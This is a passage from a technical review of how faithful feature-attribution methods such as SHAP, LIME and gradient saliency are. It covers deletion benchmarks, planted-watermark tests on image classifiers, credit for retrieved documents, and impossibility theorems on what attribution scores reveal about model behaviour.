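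No method is consistently best on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM has the best average on comprehensiveness for both models, but on Llama its lead depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where the areas are several times larger than on the film reviews. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). On Mistral its lead is only 0.003. Huang and Chan also used the same areas they report to choose the number of Grad-ELLM layers for each dataset and model, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

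Under fixed routing, Grad-ELLM still has the best comprehensiveness on Mistral, but six other methods do better on Llama. Ordinary deletion counts changed predictions, so higher values are better. On this test, Value Zeroing does best on Llama and attention does best on Mistral.

I find the comparison with random scores more informative than the ranking of the methods. On Mistral, random scores beat Input × Gradient on average comprehensiveness. Most methods beat random scores only when the target share was above about one half. Huang and Chan suggest this may be because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all, or because the methods put the top few words in the wrong order.

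### Signed explanations for images

Su and Luo (2026) present BiCAM in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. It is a method for vision transformers that keeps negative scores, which many similar methods discard. For each patch, it multiplies the attention the patch receives, the patch's value vector and the gradient of the class score, then sums the results over the last two thirds of the layers. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the elephant gets positive scores for the class "tusker" and the zebra gets negative ones, and the signs reverse for the class "zebra".

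The faithfulness test for BiCAM sets the 196 patches to zero one by one, once from least to most important and once from most to least. The score is the area under the curve from the first pass minus the area under the curve from the second. BiCAM scored 0.382 on ImageNet, against 0.369 for AGCAM, the best competitor. On two collections of photographs with several objects, it led by 0.463 to 0.427 and by 0.441 to 0.414.

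On ImageNet the lead comes entirely from removing the least important patches first. In the usual deletion order AGCAM did slightly better, with an area of 0.161 against 0.165. The lead may come from keeping the signs of the scores. Patches that count against a class are removed first in the least-important order, which should keep the probability high. A method that sets negative scores to zero can't tell those patches from irrelevant ones. SHAP scores are also signed, so they could have the same advantage.

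Su and Luo chose BiCAM's settings for locating objects, not for doing well on this test, and some settings they rejected had higher faithfulness scores.

The BiCAM paper left the only Shapley method, ViT Shapley, out of both result tables. It omitted the method from the object-location test because the explainer could not scale to 1,000 classes. This is a real limitation, since the explainer has to output a score for every patch and class. The paper omitted ViT Shapley from the faithfulness test because it "achieves only 0.294" on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A low score isn't a good reason to leave a method out, and a score on ten classes isn't comparable with the others. Attention Rollout, which the paper included, scored only 0.269 on the full ImageNet. The study therefore doesn't show whether BiCAM is more faithful than ViT Shapley.

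### New methods on different tests

Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Even within a paper that introduces a method, the new method's lead over others often changes with the test.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines attention, the curvature of the model's output, and the effect of masking each token. MACS (Lan and colleagues) searches for input tokens that receive strong attention in every layer. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) ranks tokens by how they move the model's internal state along a few dominant patterns. The table compares each method's best-known result with its result on a second test.

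| New method | Where it leads | Where the lead shrinks or disappears | Shapley method compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HETA | Soft-NC: 10.3, next best 2.05 | Deletion: 0.60, next best 0.59 | None |
| MACS | Finding the answer in a passage: 0.601, next best 0.565 | Masking test: second with 0.315, best 0.323 | None |
| DMDINTEL | Matching GPT-4.1's lists of important words | Masking test: last of three in four of nine accuracy comparisons | GradientSHAP, but only on the word lists |

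Both HETA results are for GPT-J, an older language model, on the same dataset. HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC and ReAGent scored 1.68, but on deletion their scores were 0.60 and 0.57. The bias that Huang and Chan identified could explain part of the gap, since Pramanik and colleagues used the uncorrected test. Their results also include negative Soft-NS scores, which the formula above can't produce, so the numbers must be on another scale.

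HETA's masking term could make its evaluation on tests that remove inputs circular, but the HETA paper's ablation is evidence against a simple version of this problem. On its own, the masking term scored only 2.23 on Soft-NC, lower than either of the other two components. The paper also reports that ROAR preserved the ranking of methods, but it doesn't give the figures.

HETA's other large lead is on a dataset and a metric that Pramanik and colleagues made themselves. They join an irrelevant story to a passage that answers a question, then subtract the credit given to the story from the credit given to the relevant words. By their definition the credit adds up to 1, so no score can exceed 1. HETA nevertheless scores 4.80 on GPT-J. Without an explanation of the scale, I wouldn't put much weight on the size of this lead.

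Lan and colleagues make the more modest claim that MACS is comparable in faithfulness to AttnLRP, a method that passes credit backwards through the network, and the results support this. The advantage of MACS is that it needs less memory and time. Its lead in finding answers comes from a favourable measure that counts, for each question, only the generation step at which the method did best. They score every method this way, but the score doesn't measure how well a user would do without knowing the answer.

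Joshi and colleagues write that DMDINTEL ranks first or second across the masking tests, but their figures contradict this. Three of the five new methods here (Grad-ELLM, HETA and DMDINTEL) beat other methods most clearly on a test that their developers designed or set up, and lose most or all of that advantage on another test.

### Comparisons that include a Shapley method

Most of these results don't involve SHAP, and some that do are poor tests of it. Joshi and colleagues found that GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, recovered about half of the words that GPT-4.1 marked as important, while DMDINTEL recovered 64% to 76%. This comparison measures plausibility, because GPT-4.1 marked words that should matter to the label, not words the fine-tuned model used. The masking test could have measured faithfulness, but it didn't include GradientSHAP.

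*TabSHAP* (2026) explains language models that classify table rows written out as text. Its deletion test compares its own ranking of the inputs with a random order and with a ranking by SHAP scores from XGBoost, a tree-based model. The XGBoost scores could describe XGBoost perfectly and still do badly, because the test removes inputs from the language model.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests KernelSHAP and a variant called S1-SHAP on 100 inputs, with 512 coalitions per input. Both clearly beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness and deletion area. On one of the models, the detailed curves show LIME and both Shapley methods consistently ahead of leave-one-out and random rankings, including on sufficiency.

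The advantage over leave-one-out is expected if some words are redundant. Comprehensiveness removes several top-ranked words together, and the three better methods also evaluate the model with several words missing, so their scores are based on something close to what the test measures. This makes them better at choosing a group of words to remove, which is useful, but it doesn't show that their scores describe how the model processes the intact text.

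The two Shapley methods were nearly tied. KernelSHAP, fitted to probabilities, led by 0.001 to 0.014 when the test measured probabilities. S1-SHAP, fitted to log odds, led by about 1% when the test measured log odds. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both are in the direction we would expect if each method benefits from a test on its own scale.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features inside a language model instead of to words. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are inactive on any given text. SHAP scores computed for each text initially predicted the effect of intervening on a feature better than scores averaged over many texts. This advantage disappeared after controlling for how active each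 feature was, and in one of the two setups it reversed. Scores for individual texts remained better at predicting whether a feature would raise or lower the output.

The same study also edited the sentiment of texts and checked whether SHAP identified the features involved. When the edit added sentiment, SHAP scored 0.792 at separating these features from the others, on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance. When the edit removed sentiment, SHAP scored 0.520 and 0.509, although the model's output correctly reflected the removal in 77% of the pairs.

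## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers can test an explanation method on a model built so that the right explanation is known. For example, they can add a watermark to photographs and train a network so that it has to rely on the watermark. Deletion tests, by contrast, can't settle which inputs a network uses, because their results depend on how the network responds to altered inputs.

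### Making a model depend on a planted signal

If a watermark is added to every photograph of one class, the network may ignore it and recognise the objects instead, so the right explanation is still unknown. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in an earlier test with dogs and birds, where the background always matched the label. A network trained on those photographs was accurate when shown only the animals and when shown only the backgrounds. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that reached 100% training accuracy on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, but had learned to use only those at the edge.

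Zhou and colleagues solved this by making the original image content useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and switched it otherwise, then planted the signal according to the new labels. A model that ignores the signal has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% when $r = 0.5$. In that case, a network that gets 95% of 200 test images right is almost certainly using the signal, because the probability of scoring that high by guessing is below $10^{-43}$.

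They trained 100 convolutional networks (ResNet-34) in this way. The planted signal was a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues explained these with SHAP, LIME and three methods based on gradients or internal activations, and measured the share of the scores $s_i$ that fell in the region $F$ where the signal could appear:

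$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}.$$

This share should be close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so scores spread evenly over the image would average 40%. Some of the missing 31% may be noise that cancels out in the total. For example, if the region scores 0.6 and two areas outside it score 0.1 and −0.1, the share is only 75%, even though the scores outside add up to zero.

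Zhou and colleagues also raised $r$, which makes the birds informative again. With $r = 0.8$, adding the planted signal first raises a perfect model's accuracy from 0.5 to 1. Adding it after the birds raises accuracy by at least 0.2, because the birds alone give at most 0.8. The signal's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, so it is at least 0.35, or 70% of the total gain of 0.5. For watermarks, the share SHAP gave the signal fell as $r$ rose, as it should. For the other signals, it showed no such trend.

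The watermark was also often easier to detect than its absence, even though its absence identifies the other class. The choice of removal method can explain this. Suppose the watermark fills one patch and the model outputs 1 if it is present and 0 otherwise. In an image without the watermark, painting patches grey never changes the output, so every patch scores 0. With marginal removal, if half of the training images have the watermark, removing the patch where it would be raises the average output to 0.5, so that patch scores −0.5.

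Zhou and colleagues planted a signal in text too, by changing the articles in beer reviews to "the" for one label and "a" for the other. They tested attention weights instead of SHAP, on a recurrent network, which reads text word by word. The network was over 97% accurate, but the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

### Signals the model ignores and signals nobody expects

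An explanation can also highlight a signal that has no effect on the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class paired with the signal. They classified a network as relying on the signal if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

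The tests applied four gradient-based methods, but not SHAP or LIME, to a small convolutional network and ResNet-50. The table gives the visual similarity between each method's map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. The normal network ignores the tag, so a high value for that network is a false alarm.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
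| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for the network that ignored the tag.

*Feature salience* (2026) found the same problem with five methods, including Gradient SHAP. The watermark stood out whether the training data linked it to the label, balanced it across labels, or did not contain it. The scores also closely resembled the output of an edge filter, which involves no trained model. Gradient SHAP multiplies the network's sensitivity to each pixel by the pixel's difference from a baseline, which favours high-contrast details whatever the network has learned. Some of the watermark's scores could still be correct, because a network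 that has never seen a watermark may respond to one.

A planted-signal test therefore needs a second network that does not rely on the signal. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example with a white square in the corner of automobile images. The network trained with the square was 98.0% accurate on marked images and 63.0% on clean ones, while the comparison network scored 83.5% and 86.5%. The textbook then checks how often each network's heatmap peaks inside the square.

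Even a correct ranking may not show how much a network depends on the signal. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to distinguish zebras from horses and varied the share of training images with a watermark. With a quarter of the images marked, the watermark had an average rank of about 2.3 among the image segments, although it changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. With more marked images, the rank improved only to 1.5, while the change in accuracy grew to 50 points. The ranks came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network.

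A signal that nobody suspects is harder to detect, because the person inspecting the network may have no images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the two networks' explanations on clean images. For three of the methods, the tag networks' maps had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42 with the normal networks' maps. But this difference doesn't reveal that a hospital tag is the cause, and in practice there is usually no normal network to compare with. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods could conclusively detect an unknown signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to.

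### Birds with removable parts

For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated entire images instead of altering photographs. They designed 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a bird's wings, they rendered the same scene without them, rather than covering them with a black square. They also included birds with missing parts among the 50,000 training images. If the remaining parts fitted several species, the training target gave those species equal probability.

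One study used the drop in the output for the correct species when each part was removed as the right answer. It compared the order of these drops with the order of the explanation's scores for 24 combinations of methods and models. The models included the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The methods included LIME and RISE, which averages the outputs on randomly masked images, but not SHAP.

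The methods were generally good at finding the important parts, but all were weak at ranking them. The order of the methods from best to worst also changed from one model to another. LIME identified important parts about as completely as Integrated Gradients, but its scores were less informative about how important each part was. Two methods developed for vision transformers did well, and one of them had the second-highest overall score.

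SHAP could do badly on this ranking test even with exact Shapley values, because the right answer comes from leave-one-out, which removes one part at a time. If a beak and a tail can substitute for each other, leave-one-out gives neither any credit. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately.

### Known answers for transformers

The measured effects of directly changing a language model's internal features can also serve as the right answer. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared these effects with SHAP scores for 116 features. The correlation between overall SHAP importance and effect size was 0.26 in a linear setup and 0.28 in one with a small neural network. SHAP did not significantly predict the direction of the effect in either setup (correlations of −0.05 and −0.16). In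 the linear setup, the weights of a simple probe predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) tested SHAP on a transformer called SHAPformer, using artificial data with daily, weekly and annual patterns. The right answers were the SHAP values of the formula that generated the data. SHAPformer's scores were close to these values, except that they underestimated the importance of the month. Two more general ways of computing SHAP values were further off on several important inputs. But because the formula describes the data and not the trained transformer, a low score for the month would accurately describe the transformer if it never fully learned the month's effect.

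For text, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) studied classifiers that learn shortcuts. Its method finds the attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer) involved in a shortcut, then divides their effect among the tokens. The paper compared this method with LIME and Integrated Gradients, so this test doesn't cover SHAP either.

### Evidence marked by people

Suppose someone asks a language model who wrote *Hamlet* and supplies a document that names Shakespeare. An annotator would mark the document as evidence, but the model might give the same answer without it. A faithful explanation would then give the document little credit, and scoring it against the annotator's label would count this as a mistake. Agreement with such labels measures plausibility, and it tests faithfulness only if something else shows that the model used the marked evidence.

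Outlines of objects have the same limitation. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods, including GradientSHAP and LIME, on eight image networks, most of them transformers. Methods related to Grad-CAM, which weights a network's activations by gradients, usually scored highest for placing attributions inside the object's bounding box, but more precise outlines showed that this was largely because the box measure had reached its ceiling. Even a heatmap that matched a dog's outline exactly could be wrong if the network had used the grass. Kang and colleagues compared the effects of removing patches against bounding boxes, but they treated a mismatch as a possible fault in the model instead of the explanation.

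Patel and colleagues compared MaxShapley, their method for dividing credit among retrieved documents, with human labels and full Shapley values. They used 100 questions each from HotPotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, and 95 from MS MARCO, a less curated set of web questions. Each question came with six documents. The original labels were often noisy, so two people relabelled the documents. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on 85% of labels for HotPotQA, 92% for MuSiQue and 86% for MS MARCO.

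If people marked $K$ documents as relevant, the test compares these with the $K$ highest-scoring documents using the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. With two relevant documents, finding only one gives 1/3. MaxShapley averaged 0.88 on MuSiQue with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. KernelSHAP used at least 15 times as many tokens to reach this result. If every question had two relevant documents and MaxShapley always found at least one, an average of 0.88 would mean it found both 82% of the time. On the full set of 2,417 MuSiQue questions, which includes some that need three or more steps, its average was lower but above 0.70.

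Patel and colleagues calculated full Shapley values by generating an answer from every subset of the documents and having a language model rate each answer. They compared the document rankings using Kendall's $\tau_b$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship. MaxShapley's agreement with the full values exceeded 0.5 on HotPotQA and MuSiQue, and KernelSHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens to match it. On MS MARCO the agreement was only moderate, and KernelSHAP matched it with four times the tokens. All the Shapley methods also agreed less with the human labels on MS MARCO. Patel and colleagues attribute this to confusing documents, which made it hard for the model to write coherent and correct answers.

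On HotPotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley matched the human labels better than the full Shapley values did. One possible reason is that the ratings used to compute the full values depend on wording. Two answers with the same meaning received average ratings of 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs. The full values also measure how documents affect the quality of the answer, so a misleading document that causes a wrong answer may get no credit or negative credit, even though it determined what the model wrote.

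*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces single words of an answer to the supplied text. For each token in that text, it stores a vector representing the words before it. To explain "1879" in an answer, it finds the places in the text where the preceding words are most similar to those before "1879" in the answer, and checks whether "1879" comes next. A set of tokens has the value 1 if its closest match correctly predicts the word and 0 otherwise. The resulting Shapley values describe this lookup, not the language model that wrote the answer.

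| Test of TokenShapley | Examples | TokenShapley | Comparison method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuoteSum, finding the marked passage | 1,319 | 91–93% | 76–84% (HidSim) |
| Verifiability-Granular, finding the marked passage | 197 | 82–85% | 62–71% (HidSim) |
| KV Retrieval, finding a stored value | 500 | 100% | 100% (ContextCite) |
| Natural Questions, F1 score for marked sentences | 1,000 | 0.417 | 0.412 (ContextCite) |
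| News summaries, drop in log-probability | 1,000 | 1.01 and 1.33 | 1.38 and 1.48 (ContextCite) |

HidSim compares a language model's internal vectors for the answer and the source text. Xiao and colleagues ran HidSim themselves to get the results in the table. HidSim's developers had published higher figures, which reduce TokenShapley's lead to about two percentage points on QuoteSum and seven on Verifiability-Granular. An ordinary text search would also get 100% on KV Retrieval.

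Only the test on news summaries removes the top-ranked sentences and measures how the language model responds. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to outputs on partial texts, did better on this test, but it had an advantage because it directly optimises the quantity that the test measures. Xiao and colleagues didn't compare TokenShapley with KernelSHAP or with full Shapley values for the language model.

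### When sources overlap

Suppose publishers A and B each supply one document that fully supports a point in an answer. MaxShapley gives each document half the credit. If B adds an identical copy, each of the three documents gets a third, so B's total rises to two thirds without any new information. An annotator would probably mark all three documents as relevant, while leave-one-out would give each one zero.

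TokenShapley also splits credit this way. If two passages contain "1879" in equally suitable places and either alone is enough for the lookup to predict that number, each passage gets half the credit.

Patel and colleagues describe a variant that rewards confirmation by several sources. A point supported by $t$ documents is worth $1 + \lambda(t-1)$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and the documents share this value equally. With $\lambda = 0.5$, two documents get 0.75 each and three get 0.67 each. The reward makes sense if the sources are independent, but B's extra copy would now raise its total from 0.75 to 1.33. Patel and colleagues therefore suggest removing or grouping duplicates first, or limiting the reward.

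### Whether explanations help people find faults

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations also help people who don't know what fault to look for. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and told one group about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

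| Explanation shown | Not told, normal model | Not told, faulty model | Told, normal model | Told, faulty model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps rated the faulty model lower than the normal one, but its median rating was only neutral. The medians were the same with a warning. Only the group that saw TCAV scores after a warning rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user names in advance, so it can test for a suspected hospital tag but can't find one that nobody suspects.

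The study didn't include SHAP, and participants said whether they would recommend a model, not what it would predict. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues on image tasks, in which feature attributions were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

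## What a score says about how the model would behave

People often read a SHAP score as a prediction about the model. If a patch of an X-ray has a large score, they expect a different diagnosis without it, and if a hospital tag scores zero, they conclude that the model ignores the tag. This inference needs four premises:

1. The score has no calculation error.
2. The value function matches the question.
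3. A large score means that changing the input would change the output.
4. A score of zero means that changing the input would not change the output.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that a trial's eligibility rules had no effect on its survival results.

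### Correct scores for another question

Sampling error can make a score wrong, but the worked examples below use exact scores. A mismatch between the value function and the question is harder to notice than sampling error.

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting scores and fill it in for a model that predicts loan defaults. They name the output (the probability of default) and the removal method (marginal, with 1,000 training records), and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. A reader then knows that the score for income compares this applicant's income with other people's. The score doesn't measure the effect of a particular change, such as the applicant earning $5,000 more. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) draws the same distinction and offers a Shapley-type method for dividing up the effect of changing one given input to another.

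The model output being explained also has to match the question. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* required all methods in a comparison to explain the same output, such as the log odds, because methods that explain different outputs can disagree for that reason alone.

A score that correctly describes the model can also mislead readers about which inputs are associated with the outcome. Suppose a blood test measures a disease signal plus drift in the machine, and a second channel measures only the drift. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading has no statistical association with the disease, but it improves the model's predictions, so it usually gets a nonzero score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists SHAP and LIME among the many methods that give them importance.

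### One input and six models

With a single input, efficiency alone determines the score:

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

This compares the output at $x$ with the average output, so we can't use it to tell whether $f$ rises or falls at $x$. Suppose the input is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and we want to explain the prediction at $x = 0$. Let $h(x) = 3.125 \max(0, |x| - 0.2)$, which is zero within 0.2 of the origin and averages 1 over the range.

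| Model | Behaviour near 0 | Output at 0 | Average output | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ | rises | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $-x$ | falls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $0$ | constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x - h(x)$ | rises | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| $-x - h(x)$ | falls | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| $-h(x)$ | constant | 0 | −1 | 1 |

All six scores are exact. A score of 1 means that replacing the input with a random value would lower the output by 1 on average, so some change to the input must affect the output. But a small change may not, as in the last row, and the model can behave in any way near 0 and still have a score of zero.

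### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs by treating the reading of a score as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one input increases slightly, and applies some rule to the scores. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all the rising models under consideration, that the rule answers "rising". Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all the falling models, that it answers "falling". Their theorem states that

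$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, and always answering "rising" gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result than these two strategies.

In the proof, a rising model and a falling model have identical scores. If the rule outputs "rising" for those scores with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ for the rising model and $1-p$ for the falling model.

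The theorem covers every method that satisfies efficiency and a form of linearity, which requires each input in an additive model to get the score its own term would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal removal both qualify. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal, but it would need a different proof.

The proof also requires that the possible models include ones that behave near the input in any way the user wants to test and are piecewise linear elsewhere, and that the reference data include values outside that neighbourhood. Ordinary neural networks with piecewise linear units can represent such functions. The proof assumes continuous inputs, so it doesn't directly cover words or patches that are either present or absent. A similar problem can occur with those inputs, as in the two spam filters from earlier, where the words had the same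 Shapley values but removing one word affected each filter differently.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may never produce the models that cause the problem, even if a network can represent them. If the model is known to be linear, the scores and the reference data are enough to recover its slopes. Requiring only that the output change gradually doesn't help, because the proof also covers such models.

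Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take $n = 2$ and the prediction at $x = 1$, with reference inputs whose average is 0 and whose average square is 0.75. The slope is $2a - 1$ and the score is $0.25a - 1$. If $a = 1$, the slope is 1 but the score is −0.75. The signs disagree whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. So errors can be common even among simple formulas, although training does not set a network's parameters at random.

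*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats an explanation as a statistic of a function, as an average is a statistic of a dataset, and argues that no single statistic can answer every question. Average income is useful to know even though it doesn't show whether incomes are rising. This argument defends the score as useful but concedes that it may not show how the model would behave, so a user who wants the local slope still needs another statistic. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) adds that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model and still provide no information beyond the prediction itself.

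### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary training avoids the problem, using five tabular datasets and three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs). They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test inputs per network. They moved each tested feature's value up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They checked whether one could tell from the scores which direction was better to move the feature, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

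SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all five methods were close to random guessing on the images.

SHAP failed on direction partly because the experiment treated a higher score as a reason to increase the feature. For the linear model $f(x) = 2x$ with an average input of 0, the SHAP score at $x = -1$ is −2, although increasing $x$ raises the output. The score's sign matches the slope's only for inputs above the average. Dividing the score by the input minus the average, here −1, would recover the slope of 2. The same problem may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no input lies below the minimum. Users do make this mistake, so the test is relevant to practice,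 but it doesn't show how much a more careful user could learn from the scores.

The image tests also differ greatly from patch explanations of vision transformers, because they used convolutional networks and changed one pixel at a time. Changing a single pixel rarely affects a classifier's output much. The gradient failed in these tests too, so the results don't show a weakness specific to SHAP.

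### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that would answer it. To find out whether an output is sensitive to a feature, one can draw $n$ random values from the range of interest and check whether any of them changes the output. If the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the input, a range of width $\delta$ contains a change of at least $\varepsilon$, and only one feature varies, their formula for the probability of detecting it is

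$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

There are no false alarms, because a model that doesn't respond to the feature gives the same output every time. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five evaluations detect a sensitive model 92% of the time.

The number of model evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 evaluations to detect more than 90% of sensitive models. At the same rate of growth, the 256 pixels of a greyscale 16 × 16 patch would need about $10^{102}$ evaluations. The guarantee also requires a known value for $L$.

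A user can test whether blurring a particular patch or replacing "not" with "very" changes the prediction by running the model once more. The result applies only to the replacement tried, and the altered input may be strange, but the user observes the model's response to it directly instead of inferring it from an average over other inputs.

Sampling can miss a rare value that changes the prediction. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey methods that prove whether any change within a stated range can alter the prediction, by translating the model into constraints and searching for a counterexample. Many of these problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and large problems remain a serious obstacle. One important kind of solver is now a thousand to a million times faster than in the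 early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

### Zero for the input that decides the prediction

Bilodeau's theorem is about small changes, but Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) show in *Explainability is Not a Game* that the inference can also fail when an input changes completely. In their example, a decision tree predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. It predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for arts students from non-urban households, and 0 for everyone else.

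A model predicts 1 for an honours student of science from an urban household. If all 12 combinations of feature values are equally likely, her SHAP scores are 0 for honours status, 0.083 for the urban household and −0.5 for science. Yet only her honours status matters to this prediction. Without it the prediction would be 0, while changing her household, her subject or both would leave it at 1.

If the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme change from 7 and 4 to 3 and 2, her scores become 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22. Her honours status now ranks first by absolute size, although the predictions for honours students have not changed.

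A smaller example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, shows where the zero comes from. The output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it is −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$. At (1, 1), the coalitions have values of 0.75 with nothing kept, 1 with $x_1$, 1.25 with $x_2$ and 1 with both, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0,$$

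$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25.$$

The first input raises the expected output when it joins first and lowers it by the same amount when it joins second, so its score correctly averages to zero. Because the inputs are independent here, marginal and conditional removal give the same scores, and neither avoids the problem. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar cases in which the output varies continuously, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

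Marques-Silva and Huang call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. A model can use an input for some predictions even though it is irrelevant to others, so the null-player property doesn't require its score to be zero. They checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no inputs for several kinds of misleading score. The most common kind occurred in more than 99% of the functions. The complete reversal in the student example, where every relevant input scores zero and every irrelevant input has a nonzero score, never occurred. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of inputs from four upwards, there are functions in which an irrelevant input's absolute score is at least as large as every other input's. These results don't establish how often the problem occurs in trained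 transformers.

### A different value function

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* attributes the problem to the value function rather than Shapley's rule. One replacement it proposes gives a coalition the value 1 if the inputs in it guarantee the prediction whatever values the other inputs take, and 0 otherwise. In the student example, a coalition has the value 1 exactly when it includes her honours status, so that input gets a score of 1 and the other two get 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that, with this value function, an input scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

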